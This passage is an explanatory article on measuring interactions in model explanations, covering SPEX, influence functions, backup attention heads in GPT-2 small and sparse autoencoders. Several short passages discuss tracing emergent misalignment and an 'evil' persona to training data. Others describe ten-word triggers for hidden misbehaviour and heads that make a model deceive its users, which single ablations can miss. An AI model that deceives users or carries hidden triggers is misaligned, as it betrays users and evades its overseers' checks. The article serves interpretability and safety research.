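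Tsai and colleagues show why the fit matters with an imaginary team of up to eleven people. A team of two or more earns 1 per person, minus 0.1 for each pair of members, because some pairs won't cooperate. A person alone earns nothing. When two people join a team that already has at least two members, their interaction is −0.1. But the Grabisch-Roubens score for a pair is exactly 0, because it gives a lot of weight to the case where the two start the team, earning 1.9 together and nothing apart. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 per pair and 0.95 per person, which is close to the payoff rule for most team sizes.

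### The link to generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of curves, one per input. A model of hospital risk might add a curve for age to a curve for blood pressure. Each curve can take any shape, but the effect of age can't depend on blood pressure. A GAM of order n also allows terms that combine up to n inputs.

Bordt and von Luxburg show that every Shapley explanation comes with a GAM of the model, even if the user never sees it. The GAM's terms are the inclusion-exclusion interactions of the value function. An input's Shapley value is its own term, plus half of each pair term it belongs to, plus a third of each three-way term, and so on. Very different models can therefore have the same Shapley values.

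They also prove that if the model is a GAM of order n and the value function fills in missing inputs independently of the ones kept, then n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap of order n recover the model's terms exactly. With such a value function, ordinary SHAP therefore explains an additive model perfectly, even if its effects are strongly curved or its inputs are correlated.

Additive models are often good enough, too. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four small datasets, and GAMs with no interactions did fairly well against the others. On the more complex datasets, a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the answers of the most similar past cases, had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate. Its predictions are also easy to explain by showing the user those cases. So a large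 interaction doesn't prove that the interaction was necessary for accuracy, or that the model is impossible to understand.

### Too many groups to test

Exact scores require the model's output for every subset of the inputs, which takes about a million calls for 20 inputs, a billion for 30 and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Limiting the explanation to small groups leaves fewer scores to compute, but 100 inputs still form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five.

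Too few samples, as well as too little computing time, can limit the search for interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern, which consists of only one interaction, when each output was an average over randomly drawn baseline values. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way interaction they could only detect reliably, not measure precisely, even with up to a million samples per average. Small samples also produced spurious lower-order effects.

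### SPEX: searching a long prompt

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. Their method, *SPEX* (short for Spectral Explainer), first masks random-looking selections of words by replacing them with a placeholder, and records the model's output each time. The output is the model's score for "positive" if the text is a film review, or how likely the model still is to produce its original answer if the task is to generate one.

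SPEX then writes the output as a Fourier expansion over subsets. Each group of words k has a coefficient F(k) and a parity function, which is +1 when an even number of the group's words are present and −1 when an odd number are. The output is the sum of every coefficient times its parity function. An AND of two inputs, for example, is

1/4 − (1/4)p₁ − (1/4)p₂ + (1/4)p₁₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the parities of the single inputs and p₁₂ is the parity of the pair. When each input is present half the time, the squares of the coefficients (except the constant) add up to the variance. The pair contributes 1/16 out of 3/16, which is the additive residual of one third from earlier.

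A prompt of n words has 2^n coefficients, and the aim is to find the few large ones without computing the others. Kang and colleagues adapted a technique from telecommunications:

1. They choose a structured family of 256 masks. A Fourier transform of these 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many of the original coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain one at most.
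2. They flip a fixed selection of words in every mask, so that present words become masked and masked words become present. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words. Repeating this with other selections gives each group its own pattern of sign changes.
3. They choose the selections with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to read a message over a noisy line. The pattern then identifies the group even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
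4. They subtract each coefficient they have found from all the sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so they repeat the process until nothing new turns up.

For a prompt of 467 to 973 words, SPEX uses three such families and 51 versions of each mask, for a total of 39,168 calls. That is a lot for one explanation, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

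### How well it predicts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles) and on DROP (questions that involve counting or arithmetic over a passage). They used a small sentiment classifier for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for the questions. The table gives R², the share of variation in the model's output that each method predicted on 10,000 new random masks per prompt.

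| Task and length | SPEX | Best additive method |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Subtracting the last column from 1 gives a rough additive residual of about 0.25 for short reviews and 0.62 for short HotpotQA prompts, where the model often needs two facts at once. SPEX had a smaller lead on long prompts. Terms for pairs alone were often nearly enough where Kang and colleagues could feasibly fit them. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, they reached 0.90, compared with 0.93 for SPEX. SHAP did far worse than the other additive methods, often with a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.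 But SHAP has to match the output for the full prompt, and it wasn't designed to predict the effect of masking half the words.

Masking half the words is also a severe test. It leaves text that barely reads as a review, whereas a developer usually wants to know what happens when a sentence or two is removed. Additive scores would probably look better under lighter masking, as they did for the AND gate.

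The simplest interaction SPEX found is in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is odd for two negative words. SPEX assigned the positive effect to the pair "never fails". Masking "never" alone turned the model's prediction negative.

Kang and colleagues also tried a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that the model had memorised the usual puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

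For Llama, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched that should only make the right answer easier. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

In a HotpotQA prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators only listed the sentences and never described how they combine. The match is good evidence that SPEX found the right sentences, but weaker evidence that the model needed all three together.

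### ProxySPEX: fewer model calls

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity, which is that large interactions tend to come with large effects for their subsets. If the words A, B and C have a large three-way interaction, the pairs AB, AC and BC usually have large interactions too. In tests on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removing one member from a group with a large coefficient left a smaller group that also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time on average.

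Decision trees suit this structure because they split the data on one word and then split each branch on another, building large interactions from smaller ones. Butler and colleagues mask random halves of the prompt, fit a series of small trees to the model's outputs, and calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without more calls to the language model. About 200 coefficients preserve nearly all of the accuracy.

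ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX, which takes roughly 20,000 for 100 inputs, to produce equally accurate explanations. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captioned images, because fitting the trees also takes time. With the same number of calls, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked prompts about 15% to 25% better than an additive regression did, for prompts of 60 to 512 inputs. Butler and colleagues also used each method to choose which inputs to delete, the task on which Shapley values failed for AND and OR. Deleting the inputs chosen by ProxySPEX changed the model's output over 20% more than deleting those chosen by the regression.

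ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates interaction scores directly from the trees. This avoids the loss of accuracy that ProxySPEX suffers when it discards small coefficients.

### When interactions are many or large

These methods work only if a few small groups account for most of the output, and there is decent evidence that they often do. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the top 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's outputs on masked prompts with very little error. That check covered every possible mask, so it is practical only for a small number of inputs. For long prompts, the evidence is mostly SPEX's own R², and on DROP, SPEX left about half the variation unexplained. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without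 sparsity.

Large groups are a particular problem for safety work. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten specific words are all present. Under random masking, all ten remain about once in 1,024 tries, so 5,000 calls would trigger the behaviour about five times. In the Fourier expansion, this rule becomes 1,024 coefficients of equal size, each less than a thousandth of the full effect. SPEX also sets its error correction for groups of about five words or fewer. If the ten words form a phrase, the developer can mask it as a single input, but only after guessing that the phrase matters.

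ProxySPEX can also miss interactions like XOR, where neither input has an effect by itself, because splitting a tree on either input alone doesn't improve its fit. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten five-way parities with no lower-order effects, and the trees did badly on it. They also measured the 80% figure on interactions that SPEX had already found, so it can't rule out interactions that both methods miss.

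### Influence functions

The parts can also be training examples, with v as the behaviour of a model trained on a given subset. To find out how much one example matters, a developer could delete it, retrain the model and compare. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how the trained model's parameters would shift if the example had slightly less weight in the training loss. The shift depends on the gradient of the example's loss and on the curvature of the whole training loss, because the parameters move less in directions where the loss curves steeply. Multiplying the shift by the slope of a quantity of interest, such as the error on a test question, gives the example's influence on that quantity.

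Both steps are linear, so the influence of a group is exactly the sum of its members' influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation. The actual effect of retraining without the group may not be additive.

Near-duplicates show the difference. A toy model predicts the average of its ten training values. Eight of them are 0 and the other two are duplicates, both 10, so the model predicts 2. On a test case where the right answer is 10, its squared error is 64.

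| | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| Retrain without one duplicate | 15.0 |
| Twice that figure | 30.0 |
| Influence functions, summed over both duplicates | 25.6 |
| Retrain without both duplicates | 36.0 |

Removing one duplicate does limited damage because the other still pulls the average up. The sum of their individual influences therefore underestimates the damage from removing both by almost a third. In a more extreme case, a language model might learn a fact equally well from either of two documents. The pair would then act as an OR gate, because the model would lose the fact only if both documents were deleted.

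Sums of influences can still be useful. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that they correlated highly with the true effects across a range of datasets and kinds of group, although they consistently underestimated the size of the effects. When a group is added rather than removed, they tend to overestimate instead. The sum may be enough for someone who only wants to rank a few very different groups.

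### Adding a term for pairs

Heo and colleagues use the curvature of the quantity of interest as well as its slope. This adds a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two would shift the model in similar directions. In the toy model, the added terms raise the estimate from 25.6 to 28.2. The estimate is still too low because the method calculates that the prediction moves by 1.6 instead of 2.

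For a simple two-class classifier, they also derive how the pair term depends on the examples' similarity and labels. Similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because in the second case they together locate the boundary between the classes.

They tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, by removing groups of training examples and retraining from scratch. Adding the pair term improved the estimate's rank correlation with the true effects in all six, by as much as 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples, where sums are least accurate, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random groups.

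They then used the method to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 13,534 examples from about 270,000 for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the pair term, 57.3 with summed influences and 63.0 with random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, summed influences scored 19.4 and random selection scored 46.8. Summing influences means picking the examples with the highest individual scores, and Heo and colleagues attribute its poor result to redundancy. The pair term raised the GSM8K score to 52.7, but choosing examples that resembled the task did better, at 58.4.

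Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to look for interactions among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, for 60 test images. Earlier researchers had trained 300,000 models on random halves of the training images. The value function was the margin by which a model preferred the correct label for a test image. The redundant groups were mostly near-identical pictures, while the synergistic ones often mixed classes, much as the analysis by Heo and colleagues would predict. But Butler and colleagues present these results only as pictures and don't report how much better the interactions predict the margin than an additive fit, so the study doesn't show how much the interactions matter.

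### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its data

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it misbehave in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to find the examples responsible. Training on high-scoring examples produced more misalignment than training on low-scoring ones, so additive scores were useful for a safety problem. According to the paper, however, these scores can't reveal interactions between types of example.

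*Concept Influence* (2026) traced an "evil" persona in a fine-tuned model. Ordinary influence functions mostly pointed to generic subjects from the test question, such as tax relief and cooking, while a version aimed at the trait itself pointed to themes such as criminality and conspiracy theories. So the choice of what to measure can mislead an investigator even before interactions are considered. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained small language models on controlled data and similarly found that influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under investigation.

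No study seems to have tested directly whether interactions among training examples change which data are blamed for a harmful behaviour, but there are good reasons to expect that they sometimes would. If a thousand near-identical documents teach a model to deceive, each may have a tiny influence, and deleting the hundred with the highest influence scores may leave the behaviour intact. Two sets of documents could also be harmless separately but harmful together, for instance if one teaches a skill and the other a reason to misuse it.

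Testing directly for interactions is practical when the fine-tuning set is small. Researchers could sort the data into clusters of similar examples and retrain without each cluster, then without each pair of clusters. With eight clusters, that would take 36 retrainings.

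## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

Testing combinations of components inside a trained model takes less compute than testing combinations of training examples, because switching a component off requires no retraining. The best-studied example is a task called indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

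In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads perform this task. Researchers call a set of components that work together in this way a circuit. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that information to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name movers" then copy "Mary" to the output. The team also found eight backup name movers, whose role became clear only after the team disabled the main three.

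The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The answer margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured an average margin of 2.57 in the intact model and then removed heads:

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Actual drop in the margin |
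|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The margin is 2.57 with all heads intact, 2.29 without the name movers, 2.27 without the backups and 1.27 without either group, so the interaction between the two groups is 2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72. The interaction is negative, as it is for the two smoke alarms in a corridor. The two groups only partly resemble an OR gate, since about half the margin remains when both are removed.

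Additivity works well elsewhere in this model. Removing the three name movers together does about as much damage as their separate effects predict, and the same is true of a random set of eleven heads. Testing additivity on random sets would therefore have revealed little wrong with it.

### Three ways to score a component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the model's output changes. Gong and colleagues ablate a head by setting its output to zero. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of the model makes up for part of the removed contribution.

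Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher can run the model on the sentence about Mary and John but replace one head's output with the output it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names.

The researcher can also start from the altered sentence and restore one head's original output. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effects of restoring and corrupting a head's output differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. For one of the name movers, restoring its output raised the margin by 2.58, while corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.29, giving an interaction of −2.28. The head ranks first of 144 by one test and twelfth by the other.

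The two tests agree much better when the two inputs are similar. Their rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.51 when the altered sentence used unrelated names, 0.92 when it swapped the two names, and 0.996 on a grammar task where a single word changed between singular and plural. But similar inputs also leave more of the circuit undisturbed. With the names swapped, the sentence still repeats either "John" or "Mary", and four heads that help detect the repetition drop out of the top 26.

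Attribution patching is a fast gradient estimate of the result of activation patching. If a is a head's activation, a + δ is the replacement and M is the margin, then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a), and estimate = ∇M(a) · δ.

One backward pass gives the gradient ∇M(a) for every head, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. This matters even more for smaller parts, such as sparse autoencoder features. The estimate is exact if the margin changes linearly between a and a + δ.

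### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to all scores of this kind in the intact model. Their example is an OR gate with an extra part that does nothing:

output = q + (1 − q)b.

Here q is 1 if the main heads are present and b is 1 if the backup is present. The irrelevant head n doesn't appear in the formula.

| | Backup b | Irrelevant head n |
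|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the output in the intact model | 1 − q = 0 | 0 |
| Drop from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from removing it after the main heads | 1 | 0 |

The two heads have the same values in the first three rows, so no formula that uses only those values can distinguish them. More prompts or a more accurate gradient would not help. The heads differ only in the last row, which can't be measured without first removing the main heads.

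Shapley values would separate them, giving the backup 1/2 and the irrelevant head 0, but they wouldn't show which head stands in for which.

Real backups are easier to detect in the intact model. Gong and colleagues projected each head's output directly onto the difference between the two names. They found that the eight backups together added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

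### Conditional co-ablation

The proof suggests a simple remedy, which is to remove the known heads and see whose importance grows. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. Given a set S of main heads, the score of another head u is

score(u) = E(change from removing u after S) − E(change from removing u alone).

E measures how much the model's logits change. For each prompt, Gong and colleagues compute the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighting each word by the probability the intact model gave it, and then average over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method doesn't need a label for the right answer.

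The score also has an exact link to interactions. Let d be the loss in the logits from removing a set of heads, and let I be the interaction in these losses, so that I(u, s) = d(u and s) − d(u) − d(s) for two heads. Then

d(u after S) = d(u) + Σ I(u, s) + Σ I(u, s, s′) + ...,

where the sums run over all the single heads, pairs and larger groups in S. Since d measures losses, redundancy between two heads makes their term positive. In the OR example, I(b, main) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which is the whole effect that the intact model conceals.

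With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures only their total, which takes 283 runs for the 141 remaining heads. Gong and colleagues also tried measuring only the interactions with single name movers, which takes 567 runs and did nearly as well. Most of the useful information was therefore in the pairwise interactions, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the total.

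### How well the score finds backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and compared the ranking with the eight documented backup heads. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching, in the intact model | 0.665 |
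| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP* after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than the choice of measurement, since the same subtraction improves AtP* almost as much. The ranking is good but far from perfect at the top, where four of the first eight heads are documented backups.

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, so Gong and colleagues checked whether the choice of heads mattered. They searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the logit change, and depth in the network. The result fell to about 0.40 when these sets replaced the name movers. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but the method still got 0.909 when choosing only among heads in those layers.

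The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues also disabled the name movers when they originally identified the backups. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. It contained five dormant heads, three of which were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and ablation in the intact model scored 0.444.

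This second list also shows that the intact model contains useful clues. Ranking heads only by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by attention to "Mary" gave 0.96, though that requires knowing what name movers do. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers only measurements of each head in isolation. The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 therefore fairly measures the weakness of standard importance scores, but it understates how much one can learn without removing anything.

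Gong and colleagues also froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the loss of the name movers. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The method had found heads that help repair the loss, including some outside the documented list.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Those models have no documented backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, they removed the top four induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models and more than AtP*'s choices in five. However, AtP* had a slightly higher average, at 6.86 times the damage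 of random heads against 6.70. Conditional co-ablation therefore did not show the large advantage it had in GPT-2 small.

### Curvature is not interaction

Attribution patching can be wrong even when components don't interact. Two toy functions separate the problems. Start with x = y = 1, and remove a part by setting it to 0:

| | x² + y² | xy |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching's estimate for each part | −2 | −1 |
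| True effect of removing each part alone | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the true separate effects | −2 | −2 |
| True effect of removing both | −2 | −1 |

In x² + y², the gradient estimate of each part's effect is wrong because the effect is curved, but the true effects add up, so better gradients could fix the problem. They wouldn't help with xy, where the estimate for each part is already exact but the true effects don't add up.

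Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error from curvature. Their corrected estimate adds the next term of a Taylor expansion:

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For x², the correction is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which changes the estimate from −2 to the correct value, −1. Computing H in full would be impractical for a large model, but the correction requires only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass to compute.

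Most of the curvature in a head's effect comes from the later layers on the path to the output. In three models, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For long jumps between activations, they also split the path into five steps and corrected each one:

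| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single correction made the estimates worse in Pythia-410M, where the change in activations was too large for a quadratic approximation. On factual recall, even five steps left most of the error. The gains elsewhere are large, but they may change few conclusions about which heads matter. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching already recovered 19 of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, and the correction recovered all 20. One head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching and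 12th after correction.

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be badly wrong. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components. In GPT-2 small, doing this with a stricter threshold gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation.

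None of this reveals a dormant backup, because in the OR example removing the backup alone has no effect, so even the most accurate estimate is zero. Finding the backup requires the terms that link two components. Patching components i and j together adds the term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ to the expansion. For xy, this term is +1, which corrects the sum from −2 to −1. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they want to rank components one at a time, and 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model has the same form, with H averaged over the region between the two inputs. This explains why their two tests agreed when the inputs were similar.

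### A standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is usually opposition that was already present before the ablation. The term "backup" instead suggests a component that takes over only after a failure.

Suppose head A raises the margin by 10, and head B reads A's output and subtracts 40% of it, leaving 6. Removing A lowers the margin by 6 instead of 10, because B has nothing left to subtract. The model seems to have recovered 4 of the 10, but no head has taken over A's work. The interaction is 6 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −4. It would also be negative if B were a backup for A, so a negative interaction doesn't distinguish the two cases.

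Ahmad and colleagues studied four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting them, they set these neurons to different points on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its original value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

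E(λ) = own + γλ.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, the line for its contribution to the margin is −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 when the main signal is removed (λ = 0), and raises it by 0.40 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). An ablation would show only that the neuron's contribution rose by about 0.73. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope γ a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers selected the 81 components because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ among other components.

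They then applied the method to two of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. A "negative name mover", which earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever name the model is about to give, had by far the steepest slope. Two documented backups showed no measurable response.

### Which observations separate the two accounts

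If a head switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay constant until the damage reaches some level and then rise, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change in proportion to the damage from the start. Ahmad and colleagues tested their straight-line fits on two intermediate doses held out from fitting, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation. A smooth curve predicted those doses even better, so the test supports a gradual response more than an exactly linear one.

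Gong and colleagues, who describe the same heads as backups, found a similar pattern. They weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and measured how much the margin fell when they removed a documented backup. The average drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, and it rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with each step. This increase is nearly linear, which is hard to reconcile with the backups switching on abruptly.

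But a straight line doesn't show that a head opposed the answer in the intact model. A head with a negative slope can help a little at first and help more later. To see which heads really opposed the answer, we need the effects of individual heads before and after removing the name movers, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured by patching. A positive number means that the head helps the model to choose "Mary":

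| Head (layer.number) | Role | Effect in the intact model | Effect after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |

The largest change is in a head that nobody had labelled a backup, and it comes mostly from that head opposing the answer less. Head 11.2 also opposes the answer at first. Head 10.2 better fits the usual idea of a backup, since it went from nearly idle to useful. Three other documented backups hardly changed, although they behave much like name movers. The label "backup" seems to cover heads that do quite different things.

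In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Known suppressor heads accounted for 0.32 by subtracting less, other components for 0.51, and changes in the final normalisation step for the rest. They also tested what happens when particular heads can't respond to a removal. In six Pythia models, they held selected helper heads at their original outputs, which increased the damage in every model.

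They also cut only the direct connection from the removed heads to certain later ones. The suppressors still weakened, while the helper heads barely changed. So the suppressors seem to respond to the missing signal itself, as a counterweight would, and the helpers to wider changes in the network. This isn't conclusive, because Ahmad and colleagues found a counterweight that was affected mostly through another head. The 0.51 from "other components" could also include some opposition that Gupta and colleagues hadn't identified.

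The evidence favours Ahmad and colleagues' view that the response is gradual and that suppression is important. It doesn't support the view that all self-repair comes from reduced suppression, since some heads already help in the intact model and help more after others are removed.

Self-repair may also matter less in larger models, at least on this task. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 to the margin in Pythia models of different sizes. The model with 410 million parameters recovered the whole loss, while the model with 12 billion still lost 0.38. One reason is that suppressors took away about 25% of the margin in the small model but only 5% in the large one, so there was less suppression to lift when the heads were removed. Single ablations would therefore have measured these heads' contributions more accurately in the larger model. Its helper heads were still active,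 though, and preventing them from responding lowered the margin by another 0.30.

### Removing a harmful behaviour

A component that looks unimportant when removed alone may still be responsible for the behaviour. This is true on either account of self-repair, because a backup and a counterweight both make the effect of removal smaller than the component's own contribution.

Suppose a developer wants to find the heads that make a model deceive its users. If removing each head alone changes little, the developer may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Removing the three name movers left 89% of the margin in place, even though they had supplied most of the direct support for "Mary". A similar result for deception would show that the model still deceives without the removed heads, but it would not show whether those heads had contributed to the deception or what removing more heads would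 do.

Removing a set of heads can even have the opposite effect once other heads are gone. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all the heads outside the 26-head indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, but patching the same heads after the circuit had been patched raised it by 1.08. Because the sign reverses, as with an XOR, no order-preserving change of scale can make these effects additive.

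These experiments cover copying names, continuing sequences and judging simple statements, in models with at most 12 billion parameters. They don't show that deception or any other harmful behaviour has backup heads, but they give developers good reason to check. A developer can do this by removing the suspected heads, scoring the remaining heads again and removing those whose effect has grown. Conditional co-ablation does the second scan with little compute, but it needs a set of main heads to start from, so it won't help if the first scan missed them.

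The developer also shouldn't judge the second scan only by how much accuracy drops when the heads it finds are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight documented backups, GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71% of the time. When they removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by AtP* instead, accuracy fell to 18%. But none of those eight heads was a documented backup, and removing them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more than removing the backups did.

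## Sparse autoencoders: an activation as a sum of features

Attention heads are coarse parts, since one head can do several jobs and several heads can share the same job. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides a model's internal state more finely by rewriting an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength on a given input, a feature, and name it after the texts on which it is strongest, such as texts about coffee. The method is additive by design, because the SAE can only combine its features by adding them.

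### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. In the general form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,

f = σ(W(x − b) + c), and x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₘdₘ.

The vectors d are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant, and c sets how strong a signal must be to count. The function σ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

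loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ controls the trade-off between the two terms. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

Suppose the activation is (0.5, 0.2), the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and b is zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.05. This gives 0.45, 0.15 and −0.25, and σ turns the last into 0. The reconstruction is (0.45, 0.15), with a squared error of 0.005. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.06 and the loss is 0.065. Without subtracting 0.05, the reconstruction would be exact, but the loss would be 0.07. The penalty therefore favours strengths that are slightly too small. Newer SAEs reduce this problem, but Engels and colleagues still found reconstructions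 about 10% shorter than the originals.

Real dictionaries are much larger. One open-source SAE for GPT-2 small rewrites activations of 768 numbers using 25,000 features. About 65 features are active at a time, and the SAE explains 93% of the activations' variance.

### More concepts than dimensions

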